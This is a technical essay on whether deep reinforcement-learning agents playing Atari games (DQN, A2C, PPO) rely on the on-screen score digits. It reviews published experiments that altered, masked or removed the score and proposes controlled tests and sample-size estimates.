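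However, the differences between the four changes do not fit an agent that chooses each action from the score alone. Atrey and colleagues singled out the reset and the random score as harmful to performance and grouped the fixed score and the countdown with the unaltered game, although that comparison was partly about saliency. A fixed score would have made such an agent repeat the same action throughout the game and ruined its performance, and a countdown should have been just as harmful.

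An unfamiliar picture does not explain the pattern neatly either. The reset and the random score produce sudden jumps, so for three decisions after each jump the input combines old and new numbers that would rarely appear together in training. With a fixed score, all four frames show the same ordinary number, which would explain the milder effect. But the countdown changes the digits at every step, and in the wrong direction, so it should have disrupted the agent most. The countdown would, however, reach zero after about 286 steps at an average of 10.5 points per step, and the published description does not specify what the screen showed after that. If the display stopped at zero, the agent saw a fixed score for most of the period.

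In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) describe a method that could help separate the two explanations. They divide a network into an encoder, which extracts features from the picture, and a decision part, which chooses actions from those features. They then change the picture and retrain only the decision part. If performance recovers, the encoder was still extracting what the agent needed, and the decision part had been misled by something irrelevant. If performance recovers only after they retrain the encoder too, the encoder had depended on a cue that the change removed.

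PPO agents trained in small mazes where the colour of a key and door indicated the door's position. In the test, the colour was always grey. One agent saw the whole maze and still lost 0.91 of a possible 1 in the test. Retraining only the decision part recovered 0.65 of that. Another agent could not see the door's position and had to rely on the colour. It lost 0.84, and retraining the decision part recovered only 0.23.

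In Amidar, the first pattern would suggest that false digits disturb an agent that can still navigate using the board. The second would suggest that the agent relied on the score to track time and can no longer do so. The experiment would need altered scores that cannot serve as a new clock, such as random ones. A score that counts down at a steady rate would not work, because the retrained part of the network could learn that lower scores mean more time has passed.

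### The same change in a Q-network

An A2C agent chooses actions with its actor, so its value estimate has no direct effect on play. A DQN chooses actions using its Q-values, which include the value of the state. But if a false score changes every Q-value by the same amount, the *greedy* action, the one with the highest Q-value, stays the same.

Suppose the Q-values are 5.02 for moving left and 5.00 for moving right. If a false score lowers both by 2, or about 40 percent, the agent still moves left. If it instead lowers the first by 2.03 and the second by 2.00, the Q-values become 2.99 and 3.00, and the agent moves right. The action changes because the two shifts differ by 0.03, which is more than the original gap of 0.02.

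In general, let c be the average change over all actions and d(a) the remaining change for action a, so that

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c + d(a)

The value of c never affects the choice. The agent switches from its best action a to another action b if

d(b) − d(a) > Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Nothing in a standard DQN forces an altered score to change every action's Q-value by the same amount. The last layer calculates each Q-value as wₐ · h + bₐ, where h is the previous layer's 512 outputs, and wₐ and bₐ are the weights and constant for action a. If the false digits change h by Δh, the Q-value for a changes by wₐ · Δh, so the changes are equal only if this product is the same for every action. Even in a dueling network, the digits can still affect the advantage stream because it uses the same convolutional layers as the value stream.

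Small gaps between Q-values make it easy for a false score to change the agent's action. Given the averages that Wang and colleagues measured in Seaquest, this could happen if the false score's effects on two Q-values differed by about 0.3 percent of the state's value. They warned that even a little noise in the training updates could reorder the actions and make the agent's behaviour switch abruptly. They considered the dueling design more robust to this because it estimates the advantages separately.

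If the original Q-values were correct, moving right instead of left once reduces the expected discounted return by only 0.02. But a false score that stays on the screen could cause a similar mistake at every decision, for a total discounted loss of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, or about 40 percent of the state's original value. In a game like Amidar, the wrong moves may also take the agent to positions it has never learned to handle.

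A2C reacts more gradually than a greedy DQN because it normally samples its actions from the actor's probabilities. If the actor's outputs for two actions were 5.02 and 5.00, A2C would choose the first 50.5 percent of the time. Changing the outputs to 2.99 and 3.00 would lower that to 49.8 percent, whereas the same change in a greedy DQN's Q-values would make it switch from always choosing the first action to always choosing the second. The Amidar result therefore doesn't show how much a false score would harm a DQN. A DQN might keep the same action after a large shift in all its Q-values, or change its action because of a tiny difference between them.

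### How a value error can change the choice in training

The argument about equal shifts applies to a trained network with fixed weights. During training, an error that affects every action equally in one state can favour a particular action in the preceding state, because the training target includes 0.99 times the next state's highest Q-value.

Suppose the same two actions are available, with moving left worth 5.02 and moving right worth 5.00, and that moving right completes a passage and changes the score. The new digits cause the network to overestimate every Q-value in the next state by 0.1. This does not affect the ranking there, but it raises the target for moving right by 0.099. If training brings the estimate up to that target, the estimates will be 5.099 for moving right and 5.02 for moving left, so the agent will choose to move right, one step before the state in which the error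 occurred.

This requires the error to depend on the action. If researchers changed the score at random during training, independently of the agent's actions, both actions would lead to overestimated states about equally often, so their targets would rise by similar amounts on average and their ranking would mostly stay the same. Real scores do depend on the agent's actions, so a mistaken response to the digits could influence what a DQN learns even if the digits never affect the advantages directly. Later updates would tend to correct the mistake, but until then the agent would collect experience while preferring the wrong action.

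### The closest tests on Q-networks

No published experiment appears to have altered the displayed score for a trained DQN and recorded its Q-values or its play. The closest experiment is in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained dueling Q-networks on clipped rewards in a reimplementation of Amidar, then changed the game before play began. They removed or shifted enemies, added a passage, marked one to four segments as already covered, or started the player in a random place, but none of these changes was aimed at the score.

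The network performed badly, especially with covered segments and random starting places. It often stood still until an enemy reached it, sometimes without covering a single segment. In one example, marking one segment as covered reduced its reward by a factor of ten, although this left less of the board to finish. The altered games were still playable, since agents trained directly on them earned 77 percent of the normal agent's reward with covered segments and 90 percent with random starts.

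Witty and colleagues also compared the network's value estimates with the reward it went on to earn. In normal games the errors were small, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. In unfamiliar situations, the network consistently overestimated the value.

If a future test found that raising the displayed score raised a DQN's value estimate, the cause could simply be that the screen was unfamiliar. Lowering the score by the same amount would help to show whether the network was instead using the size of the number. Unfamiliarity should raise the estimate in both cases, while a network that used the number should give a higher estimate in one case and a lower one in the other, at least where its estimate changes steadily with the score.

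More varied training reduced the damage. A network that began each training game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much reward as the standard one in all of the altered games. Random openings also weaken the link between the score and the time, so a DQN trained this way should be less vulnerable to a false score, whether the harm comes from losing a cue to the time or from seeing an unfamiliar screen.

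Researchers can already test DQNs on altered versions of the original Atari games using HackAtari, which edits the console's memory while a game runs. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested DQN and several other agents on 17 games with changes such as new colours, stationary cars in Freeway and shields moved by one to three pixels in Space Invaders. Every type of agent did worse overall, even though the agents had trained with sticky actions. The same kind of edit could replace the score, provided the experimenters counted the agent's points separately. ALE calculates the reward from the change in score, so it would otherwise treat the edits as points won or lost.

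## What happens when the score is hidden?

Covering the score on a trained agent's screen tests whether that agent relies on it, while training a new agent with the score covered tests whether an agent needs it. Only one published study appears to have compared Atari agents trained with and without the score, using PPO on two games. The agents earned less without the score in both games, but each result may come from a single training run. No one appears to have made this comparison with a DQN.

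### Relying on a cue without needing it

Agents trained on Pong can rely on the opponent's movements even though agents can learn to play just as well without them. In *HackAtari*, the first paper on the game-editing tool of that name, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on the normal game, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball. They then tested the agents in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The average result fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the altered version reached 18.1.

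The same happened with a change of colour in Freeway. When all the cars turned black, the average score fell from 31.4 to 24.6, but agents trained with black cars averaged 32.7. Similarly, a DQN could rely on the score digits in Breakout but learn to use the bricks if it trained without those digits.

A DQN that scores lower with the digits covered may not have been relying on them, because trained networks can also fail when the screen merely looks unfamiliar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested trained DQNs on recoloured versions of Breakout. The average score fell from 177 to 14 when the paddle and ball were slightly redder, and rose to 277 when all the bricks were red. Neither change affects how the game works. A test with the score covered therefore needs a control in which a patch of the same size covers an unimportant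 part of the screen.

### PPO agents trained without the score

Michaud and colleagues made the comparison in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, mainly as a baseline for their tests of reward models. They trained PPO agents on the emulator's own reward for 10 million steps, with these results:

| Game | Return, score visible | Return, score removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
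| Seaquest | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |

They describe the results as the return of "a PPO policy" and don't give error bars or the number of runs or test games. All the Seaquest averages in their table are even whole numbers, as they would be if each covered ten games and every score were a multiple of 20, the points for an early hit.

Other PPO results give some idea of how much these figures vary. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained three PPO agents on Breakout for the same number of steps, with the whole screen visible. The agents averaged 290 over 30 games, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 259 to 307. Michaud and colleagues' result without the score, 259, is at the bottom edge of this interval, and their result with the score, 360, is well above the top. So a PPO agent that sees the score can still end up closer to their result without it. However, the training setups differed,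 and the agents in the newer experiment trained with sticky actions.

There is no equally close comparison for Seaquest, but *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives results for ten PPO agents per game on other Atari games. In Alien, the average score was 320, with a confidence interval from 251 to 383, which implies that single agents typically differed from the average by about a third. If agents varied that much in Seaquest, two single runs would differ by as much as Michaud and colleagues' runs about one time in five, even if hiding the score had no effect. The same variation would produce the smaller gap they found in Breakout about half the time. These estimates are rough because the Alien agents had trained for only a quarter as long.

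The direction of the differences is slightly stronger evidence than their size. Breakout agents trained on a learned reward also did worse without the score, although the reward model worked as well as before. If hiding the score made no difference, all three comparisons would favour the visible score by chance one time in eight.

If the effect is real, it is unclear what information the agents lost. At an average of 360 points, most Breakout games probably ended on the first wall, where the score can be worked out from the bricks. In Seaquest, the agents were far from the 10,000 points needed for an extra life. The digits could still have helped the agents track time, or made something visible elsewhere on the screen easier to read. The mask could also have hidden the number of lives in Breakout, which is on the same line as the score. The paper doesn't specify whether it stayed visible.

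The digits may also have helped the agents learn without directly affecting their choice of actions. During training, PPO uses its value estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. A less accurate estimate makes this calculation noisier and can slow learning, even if the best action never depends on the score. Michaud and colleagues reported only the final returns, which don't show whether hiding the score slowed learning or limited how well the agents could ever play.

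### The DQN experiment proposed in 2016

Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the score pixels because they suspected that overfitting to them had held Breakout agents back at around 450 points. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) lists a much higher Breakout score, 756.5, for Ape-X DQN, a later Q-network that collects experience from many copies of the game at once and uses the standard screen input. A game can't end above 864, or above 432 if the agent never gets past the first wall, so an average of 756.5 means that at least three-quarters of the games reached the second wall. The visible score evidently doesn't prevent a Q-network from getting that far, but the proposed experiment would still show whether the digits slow a DQN down, help it or make no difference.

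The closest published work is Krauss and Yairi's *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They turned off the score and other interface elements in recordings of six Atari games so that their networks wouldn't rely on these elements too much. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on these recordings. Dueling Q-networks then learned to play from its compressed features, with three training runs for each version of the agent. The versions received different features, to test whether human attention patterns help an agent learn. None used an autoencoder trained with the score visible, so the results don't show how seeing the score would have affected learning.

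Other DQN experiments hide too much of the screen to isolate the effect of hiding the score. In *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games* (2021), a DQN played Pong while seeing only a third of the screen at a time. If it played worse, the missing ball or paddle would be a much more likely reason than the missing score.

### Object lists, masks and altered games

The software *OCAtari* extracts a list of the objects in Atari games and has a setting that drops display elements from that list. The setting removes both the score and the number of lives, but it doesn't change the image, so an agent that learns from the image still sees the digits. The developers assumed that an agent could easily learn to ignore display elements anyway.

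The OCAtari developers also trained PPO agents on object positions alone, and the agents improved during training. Almost nothing about the score can be inferred from the counter's position, so these agents learned without a readable score. They also received no information about colours, shapes or background, and the developers did not train a matching group that received the score.

OCCAM, a method by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, simplifies the image by detecting objects and blacking out everything else. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and another turns each object into a plain white box. If the detector misses the score, the digits disappear with the background. If it finds the score, the white-box version makes the number unreadable, but it also erases the details of every other object.

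In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO agents averaged 3,174 points with the ordinary screen, 5,880 with masks that preserved the objects' appearance and 4,833 with masks that showed the objects as white boxes. Removing part of the picture can therefore improve an agent's results. But the masks removed the maze walls as well as the score, so the improvement can't be attributed to hiding the score.

HackAtari now has more than 224 variations of over 33 games, according to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues. None of the listed variations hides or changes only the score. The closest is a Frostbite option that turns the interface black or red, which affects more than the score digits.

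### Editing the digits in a trained network

Researchers could test how a DQN uses the score digits by editing them in otherwise identical states. A dueling network suits this test because it estimates state value (V) and action advantages (A) separately. For an ordinary DQN, researchers could use the average Q-value across actions in place of V, and each Q-value's difference from that average in place of A.

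The researchers would first record a thousand or so states from a trained agent's normal games, spread over early and late stages. They would then make several versions of each state and run the network on all of them:

- *Mask:* cover the digits with the background colour.
- *Freeze:* show the same score in all four images, even if the agent has just earned points.
- *Raise:* add the same number of points to the score in all four images. A matching version lowers it.
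- *Swap:* exchange the scores of an early and a late state.

For each version, researchers would record V, A and the action with the highest Q-value. The states must come from unedited games, because an agent that reacts to a false score soon reaches different states. In a separate test, researchers would let the agent keep playing with the edited display and measure the effect on its reward.

Painting the new digits onto the image is safer than changing the score in the console's memory, because it leaves the game and the reward unchanged. Delfosse and colleagues found that some memory cells control the game while others only hold copies. In Pong, two cells contain the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites any change to one of them at the next step. Editing the cell that holds the real score could also trigger the game's rules, such as the one that ends a Pong match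 at 21 points.

The three roles predict different results. The table assumes a game in which the score rises as the agent earns rewards.

| Test | Reward signal | Progress clock | State feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | V loses whatever the score had added | V moves towards its average over the episode | V moves towards its average for the rest of the picture |
| Freeze during play | V stops rising with new points | V stays near its level for the frozen moment | V is wrong only where the true score matters |
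| Raise | V rises at every stage | V moves to its usual level at the later stage, up or down | V changes only where the score affects future reward |
| Swap | The state with the higher score gains value | Each V moves towards the stage its new score indicates | V changes only if the rest of the picture leaves the future uncertain |
| A and chosen action | Little change | Changes where the best move depends on the time | Changes where the best move depends on the score |
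| Retrain without the score | No lasting loss | Loss unless another cue shows the time | Lasting loss of accuracy in V |
| Repeat with sticky actions | Same effects | Weaker effects | Same effects |

The lowered scores control for the effect of an unfamiliar picture. Replacing the digits with meaningless shapes of similar size and brightness would also control for it.

Enduro would be a good test of the state-feature account, because its counter falls as the agent earns rewards. For an agent that passes a car every 10 decisions, with daybreak far off, changing the counter from 200 to 13 should lower V by about 2.6 if the network uses the counter to judge how many rewards are left. If the network instead treats progress on the counter as rewarding in itself, V should rise. In both cases, the agent should keep steering the same way.

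In Breakout, researchers could add 432 points to the displayed score so that the first wall appears to be the second. For an agent that has often cleared both walls and breaks a brick every 20 decisions, this should hardly affect V when the wall is full, but should lower it by about 3.7 when one brick is left. If the network instead assigned higher values to higher scores regardless of the wall, V would rise in both cases. It would be harder to rule out that the score serves as a clock, because a higher score also normally means a later stage of the game.

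### Retraining without the digits

Retraining can show more clearly whether the score serves as a clock or as a state feature. One group of agents would train on the normal screen and another with the score covered. A third would see a count of the steps since the start of the episode, drawn in the game's own digits, and a fourth would see random numbers. If the score works only as a clock, the step counter should be just as useful. If it carries other information, agents with the step counter should predict future rewards less accurately than agents with the real score. The random numbers would show whether changing digits alone distract the network.

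Each version should train both with and without sticky actions, which should make a clock less useful but leave Enduro's counter just as useful. Amidar would be a useful third game because its enemies move in fixed loops.

Final scores alone would not be enough to judge the agents' value estimates, because agents that play differently also have different future rewards. Researchers could instead record many games played by one agent and train new networks to predict the discounted clipped rewards in those games, with the score visible in one set of networks' inputs and hidden in the other's. Any lasting difference in accuracy on recorded games not used for training would show how much the score improves predictions beyond the rest of the screen for that agent's way of playing.

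The number of training runs matters as much as the design. If single runs vary around their average with a standard deviation σ, detecting a difference δ between two groups with a probability of 80 percent takes roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

runs in each group. The confidence intervals in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* imply that σ was about 8 percent of the average for DQN in Alien, and about 33 percent for PPO. Detecting a 20 percent loss would therefore take about 3 DQN runs per group, or 44 PPO runs.

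Three training runs for each version of the screen would probably be too few for Breakout. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues measured an average DQN score of 177 in that game, with a confidence interval from 147 to 208 based on three training seeds. That suggests a standard deviation of around 15 percent, which would require nine or ten runs per version.
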